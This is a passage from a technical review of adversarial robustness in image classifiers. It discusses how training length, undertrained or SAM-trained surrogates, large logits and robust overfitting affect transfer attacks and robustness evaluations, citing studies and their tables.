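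The success rate was one minus the accuracy on the altered images, so it also counted images that a snapshot would have misclassified without any attack. This raises the rate for weak snapshots, but it probably did not create the two trends. It should have raised success early in normal training and late in the overfitted regime, but the measured rates were low at both points.

The learning rate is a more serious problem for the comparison between regimes. Pedraza and colleagues raised it to reach overfitting in a reasonable time, assuming the result would resemble that of a much longer run at a low rate. But a higher learning rate can lead training to a different solution, so the two regimes differed in more than their degree of overfitting.

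Their evidence also includes CLEVER scores, which do not depend on transfer. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the change to an input needed to alter a prediction, without running an attack. On STL-10, the score stayed between 0.4 and 1.0 in normal training but rose from 1.0 to 5.0 in the overfitted regime. This is the best support for their conclusion, although CLEVER relies on gradients and could overstate robustness if the network masks them.

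However, CLEVER also rose during normal training, slightly on CIFAR-10, while the transferred attacks seemed to show that robustness was falling. At least one of the two measures must have given the wrong trend there. A third measure, the sensitivity of the loss to the input, reached about 1.4 in normal training and as much as 9 with overfitting. By the first-order formula, higher sensitivity should make the loss easier to raise, though it may not make predictions easier to change. The smallest FGSM perturbation that fooled the network hardly changed in either regime, trending slightly down in normal training and slightly up with overfitting.

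Pedraza and colleagues also argue more generally that overfitting should help. An adversarial example made from a training image lies very close to that image, so a network that fits its training images very well might be expected to classify the example correctly too. But fitting an image doesn't determine what the network does a short distance away, as Vardi and colleagues' theorem about small perturbations of perfectly fitted training points illustrates. Pedraza and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the argument, because it altered test images rather than training images.

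The transfer results therefore show only that barely successful examples made early in an overfitting run stop working on 40–50% of images later in the run. They do not show that a new attack would fail. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recomputed the attack at each epoch, on a different network, vulnerability rose late in training. Running a new attack on every snapshot from the LeNet runs, with several smaller budgets, would show whether those networks really behaved differently.

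### Undertrained surrogates

An attacker who cannot see the target but can choose a surrogate can exploit the same dependence on similarity. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) tested whether the final checkpoint is the best surrogate. They call a model fully trained at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, and undertrained at any earlier epoch with a higher validation loss. Requiring an earlier epoch excludes models whose loss is higher because they trained for too long, so an undertrained model is one that underfits as measured by cross-entropy.

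The first experiment used two ResNet-18 networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. The researchers made adversarial examples on every third epoch of one network (the surrogate), from 1 to 88, and tested them on every third epoch of the other (the target). Examples from roughly epochs 20 to 40 of the surrogate worked well against nearly all epochs of the target, and better than examples from later epochs did, so transfer was not generally best between equal epochs.

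Miller and Vosoughi then trained surrogates with five architectures for 90 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. Every surrogate reached its lowest validation loss between epochs 80 and 89. The targets were fully trained networks with the same five architectures but different weights. Four came from an earlier research group, so the result is less likely to depend on one team's way of training.

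The attacks included FGSM and several refinements of it. I-FGSM repeats the FGSM step, much like PGD without a random start. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. ILA takes a finished adversarial example and strengthens its effect on an intermediate layer. Every attack had a budget of 0.05. The table gives the targets' accuracy on adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18, first at its best intermediate epoch and then when fully trained. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

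| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.20% / 22.40% | 2.23% / 15.63% | 2.41% / 10.39% |
| SENet-18 | 2.79% / 24.43% | 2.23% / 16.00% | 2.69% / 10.87% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.79% / 22.36% | 2.74% / 18.76% | 2.82% / 11.99% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.61% / 35.42% | 5.62% / 26.64% | 6.35% / 17.09% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.13% / 21.60% | 2.24% / 15.87% | 2.57% / 10.29% |

Before the attack, the targets classified 94–96% of the images correctly. The best surrogate epochs came shortly after a cut in the learning rate, between epochs 30 and 35 or epochs 60 and 65, depending on the training settings. For all but one of the attacks, the best epoch was the same for every target. An attacker could therefore find it by testing on other models, without access to the real target.

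The gain was smaller on ImageNet. MI-FGSM examples made with an undertrained DenseNet-121 surrogate reduced a ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for examples made with the fully trained surrogate. With a MobileNetV2 surrogate, the same target kept about 21% accuracy whether the surrogate was undertrained or fully trained.

The effect also depended on how the surrogate was trained. It appeared with every batch size and learning rate Miller and Vosoughi tried, but was weaker with the Adam optimiser. When the learning rate was cyclical, transfer rose and fell with it. The effect was absent between two adversarially trained networks that resisted iterative attacks. Miller and Vosoughi did not report how well adversarial examples from undertrained ordinary surrogates transfer to such robust targets.

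They argue that earlier work underestimated black-box attacks because it assumed the worst case was a surrogate with the target's architecture and training procedure. Their results support this for ordinarily trained targets. The exact gain from undertraining is less certain, because they chose the best intermediate epoch using the same test results they report.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) avoided this problem by choosing the epoch with separate images and separate target models. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates and attacked ten targets at a budget of 4/255. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used only images that all ten targets classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary errors could not count as successful attacks. Stopping early raised the average success rate from 56.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.8% to 20.0% on ImageNet.

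### Explanations for better transfer

Miller and Vosoughi looked first at gradient similarity, the cosine in the formula above. It jumped just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 30, when transfer improved. But in many pairs of networks the similarity hardly declined afterwards, so it does not explain why later surrogates transferred worse.

Their second factor was the curvature of the loss around each image. When the loss is strongly curved, an attack can end at a local maximum that exists only in the surrogate. Curvature reached a low point at the best surrogate epoch in every architecture except MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from undertraining. Momentum, which helps an attack escape local maxima, gave a larger advantage where curvature was higher (average correlation 0.86).

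A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. This supports the explanation, but the data came from many epochs of a few training runs. Neighbouring epochs are far from independent, so the study's very small p-values overstate the evidence.

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) offers a different explanation, arguing that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. A robust feature is a property of the input that still predicts the class after any permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature also predicts the class, but a permitted perturbation can stop it from doing so. On this view, an early checkpoint is a better surrogate because robust features are more stable and transfer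 better.

Part of the evidence from Benz and colleagues comes from images whose robust and non-robust features indicated different labels. The network first relied on the robust features and later on the non-robust ones, partly losing what it had learned earlier. They also compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient after adding slight noise. The two gradients became less alike during ordinary training, which they interpret as a shift towards non-robust features. This comparison is weaker evidence because it measures local linearity and does not identify which features the network uses.

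Early networks may also be less complex, but this alone is unlikely to explain the peak. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that a nearly linear decision boundary emerges first and that a linear classifier can account for almost all of the initial gains in performance. Separately trained networks might resemble one another most during this phase, but the best surrogates came from a third or even two-thirds of the way through training, probably long after it had ended.

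Gubri and colleagues tested the feature explanation with versions of CIFAR-10 that other researchers had altered to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. Surrogates trained on either version transferred best around epochs 50 to 100 and then got worse. If networks learned robust features first and then replaced them with non-robust ones, the surrogate trained on the non-robust version should have kept improving. In the reverse test, the same epoch of an ordinary surrogate worked best against targets trained on either version.

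These results are strong evidence against the idea that early stopping helps because of a trade-off between the two kinds of feature. They are weaker evidence about the order in which a network learns features from ordinary images. Benz and colleagues could be right about that order even if it does not cause the peak in transfer.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the learning rate. In Gubri and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 run of 150 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 50 and 100, the best surrogate for every target came between epochs 51 and 55. They then trained networks with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. A peak followed each cut, though the one after epoch 25 was smaller. With a constant learning rate, transfer reached a plateau without a peak.

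Gubri and colleagues connect this to sharpness, the most that the training loss can rise when the weights move a short distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|e\| \le \rho} L(w + e) - L(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights and $e$ for the change. (Miller and Vosoughi's curvature concerns changes to the *image*.) Other estimates of sharpness fell abruptly at both learning-rate cuts and then rose slowly, as transfer declined. An intuitive reason why this might matter is that an independently trained target behaves somewhat like the surrogate with different weights, and an attack that works over a wide region of weights has a better chance of working on the target as well.

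Since the learning-rate cut affects both transfer and sharpness, the timing can't show that one causes the other. Gubri and colleagues therefore reduced sharpness directly, with an optimiser called SAM. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. An unusually large $\rho$ gave much better surrogates, even after full training.

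| Surrogate training | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully trained | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Average of the weights from late epochs | 60.3% | 20.8% |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| SAM with large $\rho$ | 85.5% | 48.8% |

The gains from SAM show that a surrogate does not have to be undertrained to transfer well. Higher clean accuracy does not explain these gains, since a large $\rho$ lowered it on ImageNet. Lower sharpness may be only part of the explanation. Averaging the weights of late epochs also leads to flatter solutions, but on CIFAR-10 the averaged network was a worse surrogate than the early checkpoint. SAM also changes other properties of the network, whose role Gubri and colleagues leave to future research.

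In their work on natural corruptions, Yang and colleagues also found that freezing the shallow layers early made the loss flatter under perturbation than freezing them late did. They did not test transferred attacks, so the result supports only the link between early weights and flatness.

### Comparing transfer attacks

The surrogate's training stage can change which attack looks best. In Miller and Vosoughi's results, adding ILA to MI-FGSM lowered the GoogLeNet target's accuracy from 26.6% to 17.1% when the surrogate was fully trained. With the undertrained surrogate, ILA made the attack slightly worse, raising the target's accuracy from 5.6% to 6.4%. Momentum similarly gave a clear advantage over plain I-FGSM late in training but almost none at the best intermediate epoch. Some of these differences may have disappeared because accuracy was already near zero, so comparing the attacks at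 that stage would require a smaller perturbation budget.

A new attack tested on a well-chosen early checkpoint could therefore appear to beat an older one tested on a final checkpoint, even if the two were equally good. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues' gain of 14 percentage points came from the choice of epoch alone. A fair comparison would run every attack on the same checkpoints, taken from more than one stage of training, or tune the epoch equally carefully for each attack. Matching epoch numbers across training runs is not enough, because epoch 54 comes just after the learning-rate cut in one schedule and well before it in another.

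More recent comparisons focus on how the surrogate was trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares surrogates on 2,000 ImageNet images and reports that examples from adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than those from ordinarily trained ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports stronger transfer from robust to non-robust systems than the reverse. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which combines several surrogates, removing the ordinarily trained ones had little effect on attacks against adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. Removing a family of architectures usually weakened attacks more. The study therefore recommends mixing training methods before architectures.

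A surrogate's robustness seems to be a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and takes one at random from each tenth of the ranking. Across attacks, the correlation between this accuracy and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

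None of these comparisons isolates the surrogate's epoch, and the experiments that do date from 2020 to 2023. They used mostly convolutional networks and learning rates that fell in abrupt steps. Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet targets included two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Transfer to both levelled off late in the surrogate's training instead of declining. The advantage of early surrogates may therefore be smaller for other architectures and for training with a smoothly decreasing learning rate.

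The choice of surrogate also affects claims about the target's robustness. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) recommends testing attacks on a varied set of convolutional networks, vision transformers and defences. In one of its tests, examples made jointly on four convolutional networks succeeded at least 99.4% of the time against those networks, but only 32.2% of the time against one vision transformer. The lower rate could reflect a mismatch between the surrogates and the transformer as much as any robustness in the target.

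*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measures how misleading a single surrogate can be when attacking classifiers that separate real from faked media. One attack succeeded 7.2% of the time and another 19.5%, averaged over surrogates and targets. But examples from different surrogates fooled the target on different inputs, and when an attack counted as successful on an input if the example from any surrogate worked, both attacks succeeded almost every time. That is an upper limit, because a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which example to use. Examples from different checkpoints of one surrogate might also fool a target on different inputs, which would make the failure of examples from a single checkpoint even weaker evidence that the target is robust.

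## How underfitted and overtrained models distort attack results

Attacking the target network directly avoids the uncertainties of transfer, but the result can still mislead if the target's training ended very early or very late. An underfitted model misclassifies many images before any attack, so the usual measures of robustness can rank two models differently. After very long training, weak attacks can fail even though adversarial examples still lie close to the original image.

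### Rankings that depend on the measure

Suppose model A, stopped early, classifies 60 of 100 test images correctly, and 30 of them withstand an attack. Model B, trained for longer, classifies 90 correctly, and 36 withstand the same attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop in accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 50% |
| B | 90% | 36% | 54 points | 60% |

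B has the higher robust accuracy, but A has the lower attack success rate and the smaller drop. B is the better choice for use under attack because it gives more correct answers. The attack success rate leaves out the 40 images that A misclassifies even without an attack.

The two success rates are also computed on different images. Suppose the 60 images that A classifies correctly are all among B's 90. If the 36 images on which B withstands the attack are all in this shared group, the attack on B succeeds on only 24 of the 60, or 40%, and B is more robust than A on the same images. If instead B withstands the attack on all 30 of the images that only it classifies correctly, it withstands the attack on just six of the shared images, and the success rate on the shared group is 90%. The percentages in the table are compatible with both cases. The first seems more likely, because an underfitted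 model probably learns the easy images first, and Mickisch and colleagues found that newly correct images lie very close to the decision boundary. Attacking only the images that both models classify correctly would show which model is more robust on those images, but it would leave out the harder ones.

An underfitted model's decision boundary is also still moving. While the learning rate is high, an epoch of training can fix some misclassifications and introduce others. Two neighbouring checkpoints that each classify 60 of 100 images correctly could in principle have as few as 20 correctly classified images in common. The real overlap is usually much larger, but a small difference in robustness between two underfitted models could still disappear or reverse after another epoch.

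### Vulnerable classes after 1, 10 and 30 epochs

More training can also change which classes are easiest to attack. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, trained a network on MNIST for 1, 10 and 30 epochs, which they describe as underfitting, the default setting and overfitting. They then tried to make the network misclassify each digit as each of the others. Their attack computes how every pixel affects every class output, picks the pixels that most favour the chosen wrong digit over the rest, and sets them to full brightness. It repeats this until the network predicts the chosen digit or 15% of the pixels have been changed.

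| Training | Digits most vulnerable to attack | Easiest digits to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 1 | 8 |
| 10 epochs | 1, 9 | 2, 3, 8 |
| 30 epochs | 1, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |

Only the digit 1 is vulnerable at all three stages. In the 10-epoch network, the attack succeeded on average 66% of the time when the target was 2, but only about 20% when it was 4 or 5. After 30 epochs, 4 and 5 were among the easiest targets. A defence built around the weakest classes of an early checkpoint could therefore protect the wrong classes.

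A different set of initial weights might also change how the digits rank, and Wei and colleagues do not report repeated runs for each number of epochs. When they halved or doubled the number of feature maps, 1 stayed among the most vulnerable digits and 2 among the easiest to imitate. They say that changing the number of epochs had a much larger effect than changing the network's size. They do not report clean accuracies alongside the comparison, so the labels "underfitting" and "overfitting" are based only on the number of epochs. MNIST is easy enough that even the 1-epoch network may have been fairly accurate.

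### Choosing architectures after short training

Researchers who compare hundreds of architectures can rarely train them all fully. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) searched for convolutional networks that resist attacks without adversarial training. The search started from an existing architecture, NSGA-Net, and repeatedly altered it, keeping the best candidate each time. Each of the five runs evaluated 400 candidates on CIFAR-10. A candidate could train for at most 30 minutes, and most of the best ones reached that limit after about 50 epochs on average.

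The search ranked candidates by

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16\,A},$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that withstand FGSM at a budget of 8/255. This is a weighted average (a harmonic mean) in which clean accuracy counts sixteen times as much as $A$.

Because $A$ ignores images that the network misclassifies before the attack, it can be high for a useless model. A network that predicts "cat" for every image is right on 10% of a balanced ten-class test set, and no attack can change those answers, so $A$ is 100%. Valentim and colleagues call this a "robustness trap", and their preliminary searches sometimes produced such models. They therefore penalised any candidate that predicted a single class for more than 90% of the images.

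They later trained the best architecture from scratch for 350 epochs, ten times with different random seeds, and did the same with NSGA-Net. The attack columns below count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERO-Net, short training | 87.5% | 33.3% | not reported |
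| NERO-Net, 350 epochs | 93.5% | 47.9% | 0.13% |
| NSGA-Net, 350 epochs | 95.6% | 39.7% | 0.00% |

Measured by FGSM, robustness rose from 33% after short training to 48% after long training. Under PGD, however, the long-trained network had almost no robustness at this budget, and Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call it robust. There is no PGD result for the short training, so we can't tell whether the architecture was robust at that stage. The rise under FGSM could come from a true improvement against very weak attacks or from gradients that became less useful to FGSM. The long runs also used a different optimiser setting, more training images and different evaluation images, so the extra epochs are not the only possible cause.

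Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because it is fast and because a stronger attack would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to close to zero, leaving the search unable to tell them apart. PGD with a smaller budget, such as 1/255, might still have separated the candidates and would be less likely to reward masked gradients, though it would take more computation.

Valentim and colleagues also adversarially trained both architectures for 200 epochs, and the ranking reversed. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, NSGA-Net kept 47.1% of its correct answers and NERO-Net kept 40.4%. NERO-Net did better against $\ell_2$ perturbations, keeping 71.0% compared with NSGA-Net's 60.8% under a shortened version of AutoAttack. The early FGSM score therefore did not predict the ranking after adversarial training, even in the $\ell_\infty$ norm that the search had used. Valentim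 and colleagues suggest that NERO-Net may need longer adversarial training to converge because it has about eight times as many parameters. If they are right, the reversed ranking also depends on when training stopped.

### How large logits hide adversarial examples

The large logits that build up late in training can weaken an attack without moving the decision boundary. Consider a two-class logistic model with the score $s\,w \cdot x$, where $s$ is a scale that grows during training. If $m = y\,w \cdot x$ is the margin at scale 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input has the length

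$$\frac{s}{1 + e^{sm}}\,\|w\|.$$

The factor $s$ grows steadily, but the exponential in the denominator soon overwhelms it. With $m = 2$, the lengths are as follows.

| Scale $s$ | Margin after scaling | Length of loss gradient | Length of margin gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0.12\,\|w\|$ | $1\,\|w\|$ |
| 5 | 10 | $0.0002\,\|w\|$ | $5\,\|w\|$ |
| 50 | 100 | $2 \times 10^{-42}\,\|w\|$ | $50\,\|w\|$ |

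At every scale, the model makes the same predictions, and the boundary lies at the same distance, $2/\|w\|$. Yet judged by the first-order formula for the loss, the third model would seem almost immune to attack. The last column gives the gradient of the margin, which some attacks use instead of cross-entropy. This gradient grows with the scale.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they would take the same step at all three scales if arithmetic were exact, but rounding changes the step when the margin is large. In the common 32-bit format, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin reaches about 17. The gradient for the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, then becomes zero, while the tiny gradients for the other logits survive. The attack's steps are then based only on raising the other logits, not on lowering the correct one. At a margin of around 90 to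 100, the other classes' probabilities become too small to store, so the whole gradient is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse these rounding errors. They divide the largest possible rounding error by the size of the gradient term that matters most, so the relative error grows as the gradient shrinks. Their remedy is to rescale the logits $z$ before computing cross-entropy:

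$$z \;\to\; \frac{t}{\Delta}\,z,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits. The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it differentiates. An earlier version of the method set $t$ to 1, while the new one derives $t$ from the theory. In the logistic example, $t = 1$ gives a gradient of about $0.13\,\|w\|$ at every scale, including the one where it had almost vanished.

The choice of $t$ matters little in the two-class case. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks at 0.278 near $t = 1.28$ and is still 0.269 at $t = 1$. With more classes, the best value also depends on the other logits. Yu and colleagues report that their version produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and AutoAttack's scale-independent loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

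An attack that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign can fail well before rounding becomes a problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence whose evaluation code left the sign out of its $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varied by several orders of magnitude, so a step size that suited one image could be far too small for another. The size of the margin gradient tended to vary by no more than one order of magnitude.

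The problem extends to language models. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that language classifiers with badly calibrated confidence appear robust because they interfere with the attack's search. Adjusting the temperature at test time (dividing the logits by a constant) let the attack find adversarial examples again. Raina and colleagues urge evaluators to include this step and note that miscalibration can be accidental or deliberate. Long training could plausibly cause it by accident, since it tends to make networks overconfident.

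### Weak attacks after long training

Comparing an early and a late network on images that both classify correctly removes the problem of unequal clean accuracy. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) compares two ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in this way. One was trained for 20 epochs and the other, which Gomes treats as the normal version, for 100. The table gives their results on training images, with a budget of 8/255 for each attack.

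| Measure on training images | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 6.5% | 44.5% |
| Accuracy under 25-step PGD | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Average length of loss gradient | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |

An evaluator who used only FGSM would conclude that longer training had made the network much more robust, but PGD fooled both networks on every image. The cosine shows that the later network's initial gradient is almost at right angles to the perturbation PGD eventually finds, so FGSM's single step barely helps. Results on test images were nearly the same, with accuracies under FGSM of 3% for the earlier network and 43% for the later one.

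SPSA reversed the order, leaving the 20-epoch network with 12% accuracy on test images and the later network with 0%. This attack estimates a direction from many small random changes instead of computing the gradient, yet it was far more effective than FGSM on the later network. Such a result is a typical sign of gradient masking. Gomes does not list this network among those that mask their gradients, but its cosine was as low as that of a network with catastrophic overfitting, a collapse that single-step adversarial training can cause.

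The average gradient on training images was longer in the later network, so the gradients had not simply vanished. But a few long gradients could dominate the average, so rounding errors could still affect many images. Repeating FGSM with rescaled logits would help to show whether the cause was large logits or a strongly curved loss around each image. Large logits would be the cause if accuracy fell to a few per cent, and curvature would be the likely cause if it stayed near 44%.

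The 20-epoch network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 81.5% of the test images, while the later one reached 97.5% on test images. Extra training rarely adds 16 points to test accuracy once a network has fitted its training set, so the runs may also have differed in another setting, such as data augmentation, though Gomes lists only the number of epochs. The rounding of the percentages suggests samples of 100 or 200 images, but chance could hardly explain a gap between 6.5% and 44.5%.

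The same sort of illusion of robustness appeared and then disappeared in a much longer training run. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 steps (1,280 epochs) as a baseline for their work on ensembles. They trained it without adversarial examples and attacked it regularly during training. After 200,000 to 300,000 steps, long after the last cut in the learning rate, the network partly recovered its accuracy under weak attacks and then lost it again. The table compares the checkpoint that did best against a five-step version of FGSM with the average of the last ten evaluations. The attack budget is again 8/255.

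| Attack on the baseline | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94% |
| Five steps of FGSM | 57% | 34% |
| Five steps of PGD | 29% | 15% |
| Twenty steps of PGD | 9% | 1% |
| Examples transferred from other networks | 26% | 27% |

With 500 steps, the best checkpoint's accuracy fell to 16% under iterated FGSM and to 4% under PGD. Even the examples transferred from other networks were more effective than five-step FGSM. They were also almost equally effective at both stages, which suggests that the weak attacks' effectiveness changed more than the network's robustness. The illusion later weakened, although growing logits alone should have strengthened it as training continued. This suggests that the loss around the images also changed in some other way, which Grefenstette and colleagues did not investigate.

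Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy under a weak attack makes this distortion worse, because it favours the checkpoint that best resists that particular attack. Clean accuracy differed by only one point between the two stages, too little to indicate the problem.

### The super-fitting claim

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the boldest claim for very long training in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*. They trained networks only on clean CIFAR-10 images, for up to 30,000 epochs. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.0% on clean images to 83.7%, and a ResNet-18's fell from 83.9% to 68.8%. They call this state super-fitting and believe that the networks had eventually learned to fit adversarial examples too.

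Their mathematical argument uses the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the logits of all the wrong classes fall towards minus infinity, every one of these gradients goes to zero. Yang, Sun and colleagues conclude that a super-fitted network can withstand any white-box attack based on cross-entropy, including future ones. But the argument shows only that the gradient vanishes, as it does in the logistic model at scale 50. It gives no information about how far the images lie from the decision boundary.

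The super-fitting results themselves contain signs of gradient masking. The cross-entropy on attacked test images rose during training, which surprised the researchers because a network that had learned to fit such images should have a low loss on them. Growing logits would explain the rise, since they increase the loss on each remaining mistake. When the researchers used a faster method they had developed to reach super-fitting, the small network had the same accuracy, 89.05%, on clean images, under FGSM and under a 20-step attack that starts from the original image. The simplest explanation is that the gradients were zero and the attacks returned the images unchanged.

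The faster method adds the term $z_s - z_y$ to the training loss, where $z_s$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes. Training lowers this term, and a margin-loss attack changes the image to raise it. The term's gradient contains no softmax probabilities, so large logits do not make it vanish. A margin-loss attack is therefore the obvious way to test the claim. Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack do not rely on cross-entropy alone, but they used cross-entropy to compute the gradients in their evaluation. No published study appears to have run a full margin-loss attack on their networks.

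They came closest with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), after replacing its original margin loss with cross-entropy. They kept its method of choosing starting points, which follows the gradient of a random weighted sum of the logits and so doesn't depend on cross-entropy. The table compares the modified attack with ordinary PGD and APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size.

| Super-fitted small network | Clean | PGD | APGD | Modified A³ |
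|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.2% | 55.2% | 52.3% | 41.7% |

The modified attack lowered accuracy by 6 points more than APGD on CIFAR-10 and 11 points more on CIFAR-100. The better starting points are the most likely reason, although A³ also changes its step size differently. After the starting point, the search relies on cross-entropy again, so an attack that used margin loss throughout would probably lower accuracy much more.

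Results for two other defences indicate how much the modified attack can overestimate robustness. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that Adversarial Interpolation kept 75.2% accuracy under modified A³ and Feature Scatter kept 72.3%. Gomes tested models from the same two papers with AutoAttack and found 39% accuracy for each. The samples differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points. The super-fitted network's ranking above nearly 50 other defences is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

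The claim about future attacks is inconsistent with the loss that Yu and colleagues use. That loss is still cross-entropy, computed on rescaled logits, and it restores the gradient whenever the logits are finite and their differences are stored accurately. Croce and Hein had already used the same kind of rescaling to show that one seemingly robust model was not robust.

A truly robust network should lose little accuracy when the attacker changes the loss. Grefenstette and colleagues tested this on an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks, which kept 52% to 53% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. They then switched to a margin loss, attacked the member networks in several ways and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The strongest attack still left the ensemble with 49.7% accuracy.

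## How robustness rises and falls during adversarial training

Adversarial training directly lowers a network's error under attack. On the training images, this error usually keeps falling for as long as training continues, but on test images it falls at first and then often rises again. The rise is sometimes larger than the differences in error between published defences.

### Robust overfitting

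Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this late rise robust overfitting. In their main experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. Clean test error did not reveal the overfitting, since it was 13.9% at the best checkpoint and 13.4% at the end.

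The same happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
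| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final errors are averages over the last five epochs, while each lowest error comes from a single epoch chosen on the test images and is therefore slightly too low. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the error in the $\ell_\infty$ run varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs. The ImageNet figure is much less certain, because Rice and colleagues obtained it by continuing to train a released model, and its error varied by almost nine points at the end.

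The learning-rate cut affects when robust overfitting begins, but doesn't seem to be its underlying cause. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust error began to rise before any cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting sets in once the learning rate is below some threshold. This may be because large updates keep disturbing the weights, whereas small ones let the network fit details of individual training images.

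Schedules that lowered the learning rate more smoothly gave smoother curves, but robust error still rose, and the best checkpoint was always worse than the best one from the abrupt cut. For a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, making the first cut between epochs 60 and 90 instead of at epoch 100 raised the lowest robust error only slightly, from 46.7% to between 46.9% and 47.4%. The learning rate after the cut mattered more. The lowest error was 46.0% with a rate of 0.006 and 49.3% with 0.05.

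### Why early stopping matched newer methods

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Many saw this as a substantial improvement over ordinary adversarial training, but the published TRADES code stops training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. Rice and colleagues trained both methods to the end on the same architecture and attacked them with the same version of PGD.

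| Training method | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

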